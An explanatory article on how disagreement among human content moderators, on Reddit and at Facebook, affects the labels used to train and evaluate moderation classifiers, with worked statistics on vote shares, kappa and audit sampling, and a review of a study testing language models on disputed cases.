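# Disagreement Among Human Moderators as a Signal for Training and Evaluating Content-Moderation Classifiers

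## How moderation decisions become labels, and how a split is measured

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on a website. On Reddit, a site made up of many thousands of topic forums (subreddits), unpaid volunteers do most of this work, and each team writes its own rules. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube set one rulebook for the whole site and rely mainly on contractors to apply it. The word "moderator" covers both groups.

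Sites also use classifiers, programs that predict whether a post breaks a rule. Some are built for this task, and others are general language models with the rules written into their instructions. Classifiers do much of the moderation. For example, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Developers train and test classifiers on labels, which are recorded human decisions such as "remove" or "keep".

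Moderators often make different decisions about the same post. A developer who wants one label per post usually discards the minority votes and treats the option with the most votes, the majority label, as correct. Whether that is sensible depends on why the moderators disagreed, how many voted, and who they were. Much of the evidence comes from raters, who label posts for a dataset or study and whose decisions don't affect the site. Raters may disagree more or less often than moderators do, or about different things.

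### From a report to a label

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator who was unsure how to judge a comment in which one user called another a Marxist. The moderator was trying out the paper's tool for sending contentious comments to a panel. The comment came from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, and where Rule 2 bans rudeness or hostility towards another user. The moderator normally looked after a fan-fiction community and was playing the part of a newcomer to r/ChangeMyView. The moderator reasoned that some people would not mind being called a Marxist, while others would take it as a plain insult.

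Suppose the comment appears on the live forum. Another user reports it, or it matches a text pattern that moderators have set in AutoModerator, Reddit's filtering tool. It then enters the moderation queue, a list of flagged items with buttons to approve or remove each one. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators, and over 84% said that they at least sometimes leave the queue to look for context, such as the rest of the thread, the user's history or earlier actions by the team. Here the thread could settle the matter, since "Marxist" at the end of a string of insults reads differently from "Marxist" in an argument about rent control. The moderator clicks "remove". The item disappears from the queue at once, and the moderation log records the comment, the moderator and the action.

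Silver (2018), then Facebook's vice president of operations, explained in *Hard Questions* that software routes each report to a team by language or type of violation. A reviewer works through a queue of reports and can escalate a hard one to specialists. Reviewers reach each decision by answering a series of guiding questions. Facebook (2021) told the Oversight Board, the semi-independent body that reviews some of its decisions, that the answers determine what happens to the post and help train the company's systems to predict whether new content breaks the rules.

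Reddit's moderation logs become training data when a researcher or developer collects them. Koshy and colleagues took 3,369 comments that users had reported under r/ChangeMyView's Rule 2, paired each with the decision in the subreddit's moderation log, and trained a language model on the pairs. The model reached 75% accuracy on 200 other comments.

If the log entry for the Marxist comment reads "remove", the comment enters the training set with the same label as a comment full of slurs. The label doesn't record the moderator's hesitation or what the moderator read in the thread. Some labels have little to do with the comment itself. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of public logs from 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial, and found that almost 40% of comments had entered the log because moderators put the whole conversation under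 review. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with a reason that the researchers could interpret. A developer who trains on every removal in such a log may teach the classifier that some polite sentences break the rules.

### Where a second decision comes from

A case is one post or comment together with all the decisions on it, and most cases have only one decision. The logs that Alipour and colleagues collected contain 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments, or about 1.15 per comment, and bots took 44% of the actions. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Koshy and colleagues that when one moderator decides something, the others very rarely know about it. A single "remove" in a log therefore doesn't show whether other moderators would agree. Every moderator might remove the comment, or only 60% of them might, in which case a single moderator's decision would still be "remove"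 six times in ten.

Reversals are one source of further decisions. In an example from Alipour and colleagues, AutoModerator removes a comment because of a filtered word, a human moderator restores it, and a second human removes it again. The researchers treat the last action as correct because that decision persisted. This is a good record of what happened to the comment but a weak record of what the team thinks, since the two humans disagreed and the last one to act decided the outcome.

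Two or more moderators sometimes work on the same report at once, often without knowing it. Of the moderators Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed, 74.5% had experienced such a "collision". Collisions are probably the closest everyday moderation comes to two independent decisions on one comment. But most respondents called them rare or occasional, and when the actions conflict, teams often resolve the conflict in a private chat. Some communities also require a second opinion for certain removals, and one moderator told Koshy and colleagues that some kinds of post were removed only after two people had agreed.

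User appeals also produce repeat decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to contest a platform's decisions about their posts and accounts. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reported that platforms had overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. Bodies outside the platforms overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to the law journal eucrim. Neither figure measures how often moderators disagree, because users choose which decisions to contest and the original decision may have been automated.

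Companies also pay for repeat reviews. Facebook's *CLARA* paper describes multiple review as a common but time-consuming way to counter mistakes. The CLARA system combines reviewers' decisions and estimates how uncertain the result is. Facebook used it to estimate how much content breaks its rules and to measure how well reviewers perform. Quality audits, which re-check a sample of each moderator's work, also produce second decisions, but under unusual conditions discussed separately below.

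Research datasets are the richest source of repeated votes, though the voters are usually raters. Koshy and colleagues hired 34 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and taught them Rule 2 with condensed guidelines and three practice questions. One rater labeled each of the 3,280 training comments, to imitate a moderation log, and ten raters labeled each of the 200 test comments. The team also used an older public dataset in which five raters scored each of 107,620 comments for toxicity on a five-point scale. To get yes-or-no labels, they counted "moderately toxic" and above as toxic. Converting a scale this way affects what counts as a split. Raters who chose "slightly" and "moderately" disagree, though they are only one step apart, while raters who chose "moderately" and the top of the scale agree.

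### Slips, unclear rules and differences of judgement

If five moderators review the Marxist comment and three would remove it, that vote could have come about in three quite different ways.

Moderators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or missing the word "not" when tired. This is called label noise, which means a recorded decision that differs from what the same person would decide with care, or from the rule's correct answer where it has one.

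Moderators may disagree because the rule is unclear. A ban on hostility towards other users leaves open whether a political label counts as hostile, so moderators interpret it differently. Adding a line about political labels to the guidelines would lead most of them to agree. Even with detailed guidelines, such as those r/ChangeMyView has for Rule 2, moderators must still judge things like whether a comment contains "excessive passive-aggression".

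Moderators can also interpret a rule the same way but judge a comment differently. For example, one may read the comment as contemptuous while another reads it as a description of somebody's politics. More careful review or a better-written rule would not remove this kind of split.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, classify the causes of disagreement among raters a little differently: the type of task, differences in how people interpret the labelling criteria, and noise. They count ambiguous instructions as noise, alongside fatigue and inattention. For moderation, it is more useful to treat ambiguity separately, because a team can fix an unclear rule by rewriting it but needs to review the comment again to correct a slip.

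Silver wrote that Facebook wants to keep personal perspective out of moderation entirely, so that in theory two reviewers would always make the same decision. She attributed variation to policies that are not prescriptive enough. On that view, a three-to-two vote on the Marxist comment means that someone made a mistake or that the policy needs to be more specific. Resnick and colleagues describe this as the position of many platforms and contrast it with the view that a policy gives general guidance and does not settle every item. On this second view, a post that 60% of people call dehumanising is somewhat dehumanising, one that 90% call dehumanising is very much so, and the three-to-two split is itself a finding. Much of the argument over majority labels is about which view fits the rule in question. The votes cannot settle this, because a mistake, an unclear policy or a genuine difference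 of judgement can all produce the same three-to-two split.

### Measuring a split

The simplest measure of a split is the vote share, p, the fraction of moderators or raters who say a case breaks the rule. If 60% of the moderators on a team would remove the Marxist comment, p is 0.6.

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two moderators, drawn at random, decide a case differently. If p is the share who vote to remove, the first says "remove" and the second "keep" with probability p(1-p). The reverse order is equally likely, so the total is 2p(1-p), or 0.48 when p = 0.6. The measure runs from zero, when everyone agrees, to 0.5 at an even split. For the person who wrote the comment, it is the chance that a different moderator would have decided differently. Koshy and colleagues use it to score how contentious a comment is likely to be, based on their model's predictions.

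Researchers don't know p exactly and have to estimate it from k votes for "remove" among n. Putting k/n in place of p gives a disagreement figure that is on average only (n-1)/n of the true value, because the formula in effect also pairs each voter with himself, and those pairs always agree. Counting only pairs of different voters corrects this. Among n voters there are n(n-1)/2 such pairs, of which k(n-k) disagree, so the estimate is 2k(n-k)/(n(n-1)). For three votes out of five, six of the ten pairs disagree and the estimate is 0.6. That is above 0.5, the maximum for a whole population, but the estimates are right on average over many panels. A single vote gives no information about disagreement, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

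Entropy measures how uncertain the next vote is, in bits: -p log₂ p - (1-p) log₂(1-p). It is zero for a unanimous population and one for an even split, and it ranks cases in the same order as pairwise disagreement. However, entropy gives more weight to small minorities. When one moderator in ten dissents, entropy is at 47% of its maximum and pairwise disagreement is at 36%.

The table gives both measures for several vote shares, together with what small panels would do if each member voted independently.

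| Share who would remove (p) | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy (bits) | Three votes are unanimous | A majority of five says "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 28% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 37% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 52% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 73% | 0.9% |

These measures describe one case at a time. To measure agreement across a set of cases, researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters in moderation because most comments break no rule, and two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if they choose their few removals at random.

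Jacob Cohen's 1960 version of kappa compares two people. It equals (A - C)/(1 - C), where A is the share of cases on which they agree and C is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own removal rate but chose what to remove at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two moderators review 100 comments. Both keep 92, both remove 2, and they split on the other 6, with each removing 3 that the other keeps. They agree on 94%. Each removes 5% of the comments, so by chance they would both keep 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both remove 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, which makes C = 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905), or about 0.37. If the same pair each removed half of the comments in another queue and again split on 6 in 100, agreement would still be 94%, but C would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.88.

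Both figures are correct. The 94% measures how often the choice of moderator makes no difference to the outcome. The 0.37 reflects how little the two moderators agreed on removals. Of the 8 comments that at least one of them wanted to remove, both wanted to remove only 2. Those 8 comments matter most for training a classifier, which has to learn what a violation looks like.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two voters per case, who need not be the same people each time. It pools everyone's removal rate into a single average, q, and equals 1 minus the average pairwise disagreement divided by 2q(1-q). In the example above it gives the same 0.37, because the two moderators remove at the same rate. Because the formula depends on q, one should not compare kappas across communities without looking at how common violations are. Koshy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Reddit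 moderators disagreed on 23% of comments, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. That kappa is higher than in the worked example, even though the moderators disagreed almost four times as often. The two numbers imply that around three labels in ten were of the rarer kind, so chance alone would have produced far more disagreement than in the worked example.

Kappa measures whether moderators agree with one another, so it can be high even when they misread a rule in the same way. Researchers often cite a high kappa to justify a reference label, the label against which they score a classifier, but Resnick and colleagues show that even datasets above the customary thresholds can produce misleading scores.

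### How little a few votes tell

Most datasets have three or five votes per comment, which is too few to label close cases reliably. If 60% of all moderators would remove the Marxist comment, a majority of five will still vote to keep it about 32% of the time. A second panel of five may well reverse the label, even if the comment, the rule and everyone's opinion stay the same. Adding voters helps slowly. A majority of eleven would still keep the comment about 25% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five about 15%.

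Majority voting works much better on clear cases. If 90% of moderators would remove a comment, a single moderator keeps it 10% of the time, and a majority of five keeps it less than 1% of the time. This is the main argument for majority voting, and it is a good one when dissent comes from slips. On the contested comment, however, using five votes reduces the chance of a minority decision only from 40% to 32%.

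Unanimity among three moderators is weaker evidence of wider agreement than it looks. If moderators are evenly divided on a comment, three votes will still all match 25% of the time. They will match 52% of the time when 80% of moderators agree, and 73% of the time when 90% agree. Sorting comments into "clear" and "disputed" on three votes will therefore mislabel about 25% of evenly divided comments as clear and about 27% of comments with 90% agreement as disputed.

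Estimates of disagreement are much more reliable when averaged over many comments than for a single comment. The pairwise estimate is right on average even with two votes per comment, so a site that got second opinions on a random thousand comments could state its overall rate of disagreement with some confidence, but it would still know very little about any one of them.

### When votes can be compared

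These calculations all assume that moderators vote independently, see the same context, and apply the same version of the rule. In everyday moderation, each of these assumptions is often false.

Moderators see different context because they look for it in different places. One moderator whom Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed checks whether the author of a borderline comment has a history of trolling, including in other subreddits. Another refuses on principle to consider behavior outside the community. If those two disagree about the Marxist comment, they may be reading Rule 2 the same way but judging different evidence. In a study, researchers can give every rater the same context. Koshy and colleagues showed each rater the comment, the comment it replied to and the post at the top of the thread. Moderation logs, however, do not record what a moderator read before deciding.

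The version of the rule is hard to hold constant. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated for Facebook in Phoenix. Official policy changes typically arrived every other Wednesday, but further guidance came almost daily, often as posts in a feed that was not in chronological order. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Two moderators who handled that video on the same afternoon could both have followed instructions and still split.

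Moderators can also make errors because a rule has gone missing. In 2021 the Oversight Board found that Facebook had misplaced a piece of guidance from 2017 on how to apply its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The Board recommended that the company restore the guidance and, where necessary, remove from its classifiers' training data the errors that moderators had made without it. Facebook restored the guidance but declined to change the training data, arguing that the guidance had never been part of the guiding questions whose answers train the classifiers. This argument is not fully convincing. The company itself says that supplementary guidance of this kind makes moderators' decisions more accurate, and the classifiers learn from those decisions, so the loss of the guidance may have changed some labels.

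Independence is the condition that fails most often. A Reddit moderator can check the log to see what colleagues have already done about a comment or its author. Of the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey, 58% consult colleagues while reviewing reports, and some leave reports they are unsure about for someone more experienced. These habits are sensible for running a forum, but they mean that a second decision often repeats the first instead of being an independent judgment.

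Recorded disagreement understates how divided moderators are when one sometimes copies another's decision. Two independent moderators would disagree 48% of the time on the Marxist comment, where p = 0.6. If the second moderator sees the first decision and simply goes along with it half the time, recorded disagreement drops to 24%. An analyst who assumed the votes were independent would infer a vote share of about 0.86 and conclude that the comment was a fairly clear violation.

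Logs can also mislead in the other direction. On Reddit, a second moderator who reviews a removed comment and disagrees with the removal restores it, which the log records as a reversal. If they agree, they have no reason to do anything, so the log gains no entry. When a removal has no reversal, several moderators may have checked and approved it, or nobody may have looked at it again.

Discussion before the decision has a similar effect. Newton reported that during breaking news, moderators in Phoenix tried to agree on whether a graphic image broke the rules, and that they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer and managers had to walk the floor to correct it. Twelve identical decisions made after such a discussion are closer to one independent judgment than to twelve. Koshy and colleagues addressed this in their panel tool by hiding which way others have voted until a moderator has voted.

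### Audits that grade moderators on agreement

Quality audits should be the best evidence on disagreement among paid moderators, because a second trained reviewer applies the same policy and the company chooses which decisions to check instead of waiting for complaints. Facebook's audits are the best documented, but most of the detail dates from 2018 to 2020, and much of it comes from former moderators, some of whom were suing the company at the time.

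Silver described a weekly audit of a sample of reviewers' decisions, with further audits of the auditors. Newton reported that Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator in Phoenix made in a week, or 3 to 4%. A quality auditor, who also worked for Cognizant and earned a dollar an hour more, reviewed them, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the auditor's decisions. These reviews produced an "accuracy" score. Facebook's target was 95%, the site's score hovered around 92%, and a moderator who fell below 95% could lose their job. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's Stern School of Business, gives the general goal for moderation sites as 98%.

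Accuracy here means agreement with the auditor. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel objected that if he and the auditor both let through an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct. Moderators also have to select the reason for a removal from a list, and the right action with the wrong reason counts as an error. If Miguel had removed the Marxist comment as bullying and the auditor had considered it hate speech, the decision would have been marked wrong even though both agreed on removal. So the 8% of audited decisions that counted as errors in Phoenix cannot be used to estimate how often two reviewers would treat a post differently.

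The larger problem is that such a score can change the decisions themselves. A moderator who would keep the Marxist comment, but knows that the auditors on her site remove political labels, has a strong reason to remove it. If all her colleagues do the same, recorded agreement on such comments approaches 100% even though their own judgements remain split six to four. The small audit sample adds to the pressure. With 60 audited decisions a week, a moderator whose long-run agreement with the auditors is exactly 95% will still fall below the line in about 35% of weeks by chance, which leaves her little room to act on an unpopular reading of the policy.

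Moderators could dispute an error, which was known as getting the point back. Barrett reports that Clifford Jeudy, who moderated for Facebook in Tampa, estimated that he had two-thirds of his errors overturned. Another former moderator, Christopher Gray, deleted an image of an adult's foot pressing on the chest of a limp baby, which he took to show a violent death. The auditor thought the evidence of death was insufficient and would not change the ruling, so Gray's decision was recorded as incorrect and the image was restored. These were substantive disagreements about what a picture showed and how much proof the policy required. The final score counts Gray's disagreement as an error, and it leaves out disagreements that moderators won, because those errors were removed.

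This process has had some limited outside scrutiny. In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of academics and other experts, to assess the enforcement figures it publishes. Writing for the company, Plumb (2019) reported in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group found the audit system well designed, if Facebook carried it out as described. The group also wanted Facebook to publish how accurate its enforcement was and how often people disagreed with its decisions. The condition on the group's finding matters because, as Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) acknowledges, the company had not set up the group to audit its data labelling, and the experts worked from the processes and information Facebook gave them.

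An audit could provide good evidence about disagreement if the auditor decided each post without seeing the moderator's answer and the company kept both answers on file, regardless of how the dispute over points ended. Silver does not say whether Facebook's auditors could see the moderators' answers.

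## How often moderators disagree, and whether disputed cases are harder

Researchers have come close to such a blind audit on Reddit. When Koshy and colleagues built *Venire* in 2024, they knew of only two studies that had measured how often moderators of the same community disagree. Both used surveys in which moderators judged old comments from a subreddit. Their answers did not affect the subreddit, and no employer scored them on agreement.

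### Two audits of subreddit moderators

Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, ran the smaller audit. Four of the forum's 19 moderators reviewed 134 comments, with two moderators on each, and picked the rule, if any, that each comment broke. The two moderators disagreed on 14% of the comments. (The *Venire* paper gives this result as 13% in one place and 16% in another.)

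The researchers mostly chose comments that had been reported or removed. For each of the forum's five rules, they looked for comments that users had reported and moderators had removed, comments removed without a report, comments reported under a different rule, and comments that had stayed up after a report. Only 20 of the 134 comments had been neither reported nor removed. Most comments on a forum are like those 20, so two moderators would probably disagree on far fewer than 14% of all comments. The sample is also small. Chance alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 21%, and four volunteers may not represent a team of 19.

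Lucas, Alm and Bailey (2019), in *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse*, ran the other audit with moderators of Reddit's science community and found 23% disagreement and a kappa of 0.46. According to the *Venire* paper, those figures come from 222 comments with two judgements each, so the margin of error on the disagreement rate runs from about 18% to 29%. The science community's rules may be harder to apply. As Lucas (2019) explains in *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*, its moderators try to hold comments to a high scientific standard, and people can disagree about whether a comment meets that standard even when nobody is rude.

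Neither average shows how the disagreement is spread across comments. A team would have a 14% disagreement rate if its members split 92% to 8% on every comment, or if they split evenly on 28% of comments and were unanimous on the rest. In the first case, the majority of a few votes would nearly always match the team's view. In the second, chance would decide more than a quarter of the labels, however many people voted. Two votes per comment are not enough to distinguish these cases.

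Both audits also compared moderators' survey answers with what had actually happened to the comments, and found a mismatch about a quarter of the time. The r/ChangeMyView paper gives 26%. The *Venire* paper lists 28% and 26% for the two audits but gives the sample sizes in an order that doesn't fit, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which audit, though the difference is too small to matter much.

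On r/ChangeMyView, moderators' survey answers differed from the recorded live decision 26% of the time and from a colleague's survey answer 14% of the time. If a live decision were just another moderator's independent vote, the two rates would be about the same. Live moderators may have checked the user's history or hurried, and the record also counts a comment as kept if no moderator ever opened it. The researchers treat these numbers as tentative because the audit was a pilot for a larger survey, but the gap suggests that a label taken from a log is a worse guide to a moderator's considered judgement than a colleague's answer would be.

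Ordinary forum members rated the same 134 comments and disagreed with each other 28% of the time, twice the moderators' rate. They had not yet been shown the rules and saw a slightly different screen, so the gap does not come purely from experience. Still, estimates of moderator disagreement based on the votes of users or paid raters may well be too high.

### Disputes in the public logs

Logs are far larger than these audits. Alipour and colleagues studied 24 subreddits with 783 human moderators and 67 bots, which they identified by words such as "auto" or "bot" in their usernames. The data stop on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, because language models might have changed how moderators work after that.

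In this study, a case is disputed if one moderator approved the comment and another removed it. Bots count as moderators. The researchers sorted all cases into four groups by whether the case was disputed and whether a bot took part.

Disputed cases account for 578,251 of the logged actions, or 13.54%. The paper describes this as one in seven moderation cases, but the figure counts actions, and each disputed case involves at least two. There are therefore at most about 289,000 disputed cases, under 8% of the 3.7 million comments.

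Alipour and colleagues give two figures for bots' role in disputes that seem to contradict each other. They write that 46% of disputed cases include at least one bot, but also that in 87% of disputes a bot acted first and a human acted last. The figures are consistent only if 46% is the share of actions in disputed cases that bots took. When a bot removes a comment and a human restores it, for example, the bot takes half the actions in that case. On that reading, 87% is the share of disputes in which a human overruled a bot.

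In 93% of the cases that began with a bot and ended with a human, the bot removed the comment and a human approved it immediately afterwards. These cases may arguably not be disagreements, because moderators can set AutoModerator to hold suspicious comments in the queue until someone has reviewed them. In at least one community, a bot posted the notice "We are spam filtering all comments by default." Where a team works this way, approving a held comment is a routine step, but it is counted in the data as a dispute.

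Only 7.8% of disputes begin and end with a human, which is at most about 22,500 comments in five years, or around 1% of the comments on which a human acted. In the audits, moderators disagreed on 14% and 23% of comments. The rate in the log is probably lower mainly because few logged comments get a second look, though the audits also used more contentious comments. If a colleague would disagree with one decision in seven, but only 7% of decisions were checked, the log would show disputes on 1% of comments.

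By the paper's totals, roughly half or more of the comments with several logged actions were disputed, because a moderator who agrees with an earlier decision usually has no action to log. The dispute rate from the same log is therefore under 8% or about 50%, depending on the denominator, and neither figure measures the chance that two moderators would disagree.

When one human moderator reversed another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average (95% interval: 37 to 65 days). This average covers the 11,587 pairs of opposite actions for which the researchers could find both joining dates. They interpret the gap as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. That may explain part of it, but 51 days is not much in teams whose joining dates span more than a decade. Some of the gap could also come from how experience is measured, since the researchers count each moderator's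 experience up to their own action, and the reversal always comes later. Seniority also doesn't show who was right, and a newer moderator who still thinks the comment should be removed may decide not to contest the reversal.

### Figures from commercial platforms

The 8% error rate in Facebook's Phoenix audits suggests higher agreement among paid moderators, but the audits used a random sample with plenty of easy posts, and the moderators' jobs depended on agreeing. On Slashdot, a technology news site where moderators review one another's decisions, reviewers judged the decision fair in 92% of reviews, according to an older study that Koshy and colleagues cite in their r/ChangeMyView paper. A reviewer can think a removal fair and still have preferred to keep the comment, so the 8% of unfavourable reviews probably understate how often moderators would disagree if each made a fresh decision.

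Some evidence now suggests that grading people on agreement changes how they vote. Volunteers in X's Community Notes programme rate notes that other users write to add context to posts, and X scores the volunteers on whether they agree with the eventual consensus. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that this scoring was associated with strategic conformity among raters in the minority, less activity on controversial content and worse predictions by X's own model. Giving more weight instead to raters whose behaviour was stable, whether or not they matched the consensus, improved predictions on new data. These volunteers don't enforce rules and have no wages at stake. A contractor in Phoenix had much more to lose, so the pressure to conform was presumably stronger there.

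Appeal figures have the opposite bias, and it can be large. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users contest 20 of the removals, and the platform restores 6 posts. It has reversed 30% of the contested removals, about the same as in Pingen's figures for the EU, but only 0.6% of all removals. A fresh review of all 1,000 posts might find that moderators disagree on 2% or on 20%, and the appeal figures would be consistent with either.

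A platform would have to separate reversals of human decisions from reversals of automated ones to publish a more useful figure. Reversing an automated decision is similar to a Reddit moderator restoring a comment that AutoModerator removed.

### Which rules produce disputes

Moderators and bots on Reddit sometimes record a reason for an action. Alipour and colleagues grouped 29,000 different wordings of these reasons into 472 clusters and manually assigned each cluster to a type of rule. They left out comments logged only because a whole thread was under review.

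Trolling, or posting to provoke people, accounts for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Disputed cases also have a larger share of hate speech (9%), harassment (7%) and brigading (8%), in which users of one subreddit enter another to sway a discussion. Suicide makes up 1.5% of disputed cases and hardly appears among undisputed ones. Moderators seldom dispute cases about spam or format rules, and the latter make up about 11% of undisputed cases. These percentages are shares of each group, so they don't mean that moderators dispute most accusations of trolling.

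The pattern is roughly what one would expect if moderators disagree about things they can't determine from the comment alone. Anyone can count the characters in a title. To recognise a brigade, a moderator has to know where the users came from, and the individual comments may be polite. Trolling depends on intent, and two people can infer different intents from the same sentence.

However, crude filters produce many of the disputes, even under the serious-sounding rules. AutoModerator removed a comment by somebody who jokingly called himself a "europoor" because the word was on a list meant to catch racism. It removed another comment under a ban on transgender topics because it matched the letters "tren" inside "entrenched". Human moderators reversed removals like these, and probably didn't find the decisions difficult.

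Communities also differ in whether moderators correct the filter. In political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for containing words such as "idiot", including one in which a user described himself scrolling through comments "like an idiot". Moderators rarely reversed those removals. A bad removal by a word filter therefore counts as a disputed case only where moderators check their bots closely enough to reverse it.

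When the researchers grouped disputed comments by topic, one large theme was complaints about bans, removals and Reddit's management, and another was notices posted by bots. A model trained to predict disputes from this log would learn something about ambiguous speech, but also about word filters, conflicts involving moderators and routine administration.

### Whether disputed comments are harder to judge

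To test whether disputed cases are harder, Alipour and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from each of the 24 subreddits. Half were disputed, and among both disputed and undisputed cases, equal numbers had ended in removal and approval. They then measured how well a model could predict the final action from the comment's text.

Their measure, pointwise V-information, compares two predictions of whether a comment was removed or approved, one from a model given the text and the other based only on how common removals and approvals are. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the first prediction assigned to the actual action, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the second assigned to it. The V stands for the family of models used, in this case RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained on part of the sample and tested on the rest.

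Half the cases ended in removal, so the guesser always gives removal a probability of about 50%. If the model gives removal a probability of 80% for a comment that the moderators did remove, the score is log₂ 0.8 - log₂ 0.5, or 0.68 bits. If the text doesn't improve the model's prediction, the probability stays at 50% and the score is zero. If the model gives the true outcome a probability of only 10%, the score is -2.3 bits, which means the text was misleading.

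Comments that human moderators disputed among themselves were harder to predict than comments that humans handled without a dispute, scoring lower at almost every point of the distribution. Comments where a human overruled a bot were easier to predict, scoring higher than the undisputed human cases. Undisputed cases in which a bot took part scored about as low as the human disputes.

Six language models showed the same pattern. Each received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, but not the thread, and chose whether to approve or remove the comment. The table gives their macro-F1, which is the average of one score for approvals and one for removals, each reflecting both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 on an even mix of approvals and removals.

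| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, bot involved | Disputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Whether a case was disputed is a poor predictor of how well a model will do on it. The models did about equally badly on human disputes and on bot decisions that nobody had reversed, and they did noticeably better on the other two groups. A developer who treated the disputes in a log as the hard cases would collect thousands of easy ones, where a word filter had made a mistake, and would miss the bot decisions that these models predicted worst.

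The comparison between groups is a little rough because the researchers balanced removals and approvals across all disputed cases and across all undisputed cases, but not within each of the four groups. Bots mostly remove and the humans who overrule them mostly approve, so the groups probably have different proportions of removals and approvals, which can affect both measures.

The removal of a comment may be hard to predict even when the comment is easy to understand. One of the human disputes with very low scores is a cheerful comment from somebody who was pleased that things were going up again and was buying during quiet time at work. Moderators removed it, although the model had given removal only about a 9% chance. The reason was presumably in the thread, the author's history or a rule about the topic. Many bot removals probably depend on information outside the comment too, since moderators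 also set bots to act on new accounts or low reputation scores.

Another problem with human disputes is that the recorded answer is only the last moderator's. If a team would split six to four on a comment, even a model that predicted the team's opinions perfectly could match the recorded answer only 60% of the time. That limit may explain some of the drop from 0.61 to 0.51, and missing context or subtle comments may explain the rest. The study cannot separate these causes.

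One should be cautious about Alipour and colleagues' conclusion that disputed cases are inherently harder and that improving language models is an unpromising answer. Pointwise V-information measures difficulty for a particular model family, here RoBERTa, which is old. The six language models date from 2024 and 2025, most were small even then, and developers have since released far stronger ones, so the scores may not apply to newer models. But a stronger model still can't use a thread that isn't in its input, or predict which of two disagreeing moderators will act last. On the undisputed human cases, Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.01 more than Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters, so size alone was not the obstacle there.

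Including a community's written rules in the prompt may not help a classifier. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested several classifiers on 97 subreddits, with 100 cases from each. ChatGPT did no better with a subreddit's name and official rules than with the name alone. Models with information about the particular subreddit did better than versions without it, so local practice matters, but the written rules often don't describe it. The test did not separate disputed cases from undisputed ones.

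Alipour and colleagues also examined when Llama 3.3 70B matched a particular moderator's action in disputed cases. The clarity of the text, measured by pointwise V-information, mattered most. In their statistical model, a rise of two standard deviations in this measure increases the chance of a match from about 53% to 65%, while the same rise in the moderator's experience adds only about three percentage points. The chance also varied by community, from roughly 46% to 60% across a typical range of subreddits. Llama matched removals more often than approvals.

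### Undisputed comments that only one person saw

All these comparisons use undisputed cases as the baseline. By the study's totals, about 90% or more of these cases had exactly one logged action, with no sign that another moderator had looked at them. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan note that Reddit now shows moderators when colleagues are active in the queue. This should make accidental second reviews even rarer.

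This probably makes the human disputes look too similar to the rest. If a second moderator would have disagreed with 14% of the single decisions, many comments in the undisputed group belong with the disputes, and the true gap in difficulty between agreed and contested comments is wider than the gap between 0.61 and 0.51. The problem may be worse for bot decisions. Humans often restored what bots had removed, so some of the unreversed removals are likely to be mistakes that nobody noticed, and the study scores a model as wrong for not repeating them.

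Moderators also choose which cases to work on. Koshy and colleagues point out that raters in a study receive cases at random, while a Reddit moderator can skip a comment. One moderator who tried *Venire* spoke of "leaving the complicated stuff for someone else". If three moderators open the Marxist comment from r/ChangeMyView, feel unsure and move on, and a fourth removes it without much thought, the log shows one action and no dispute. The case then looks easy in the data, even though three people found it hard enough to avoid.

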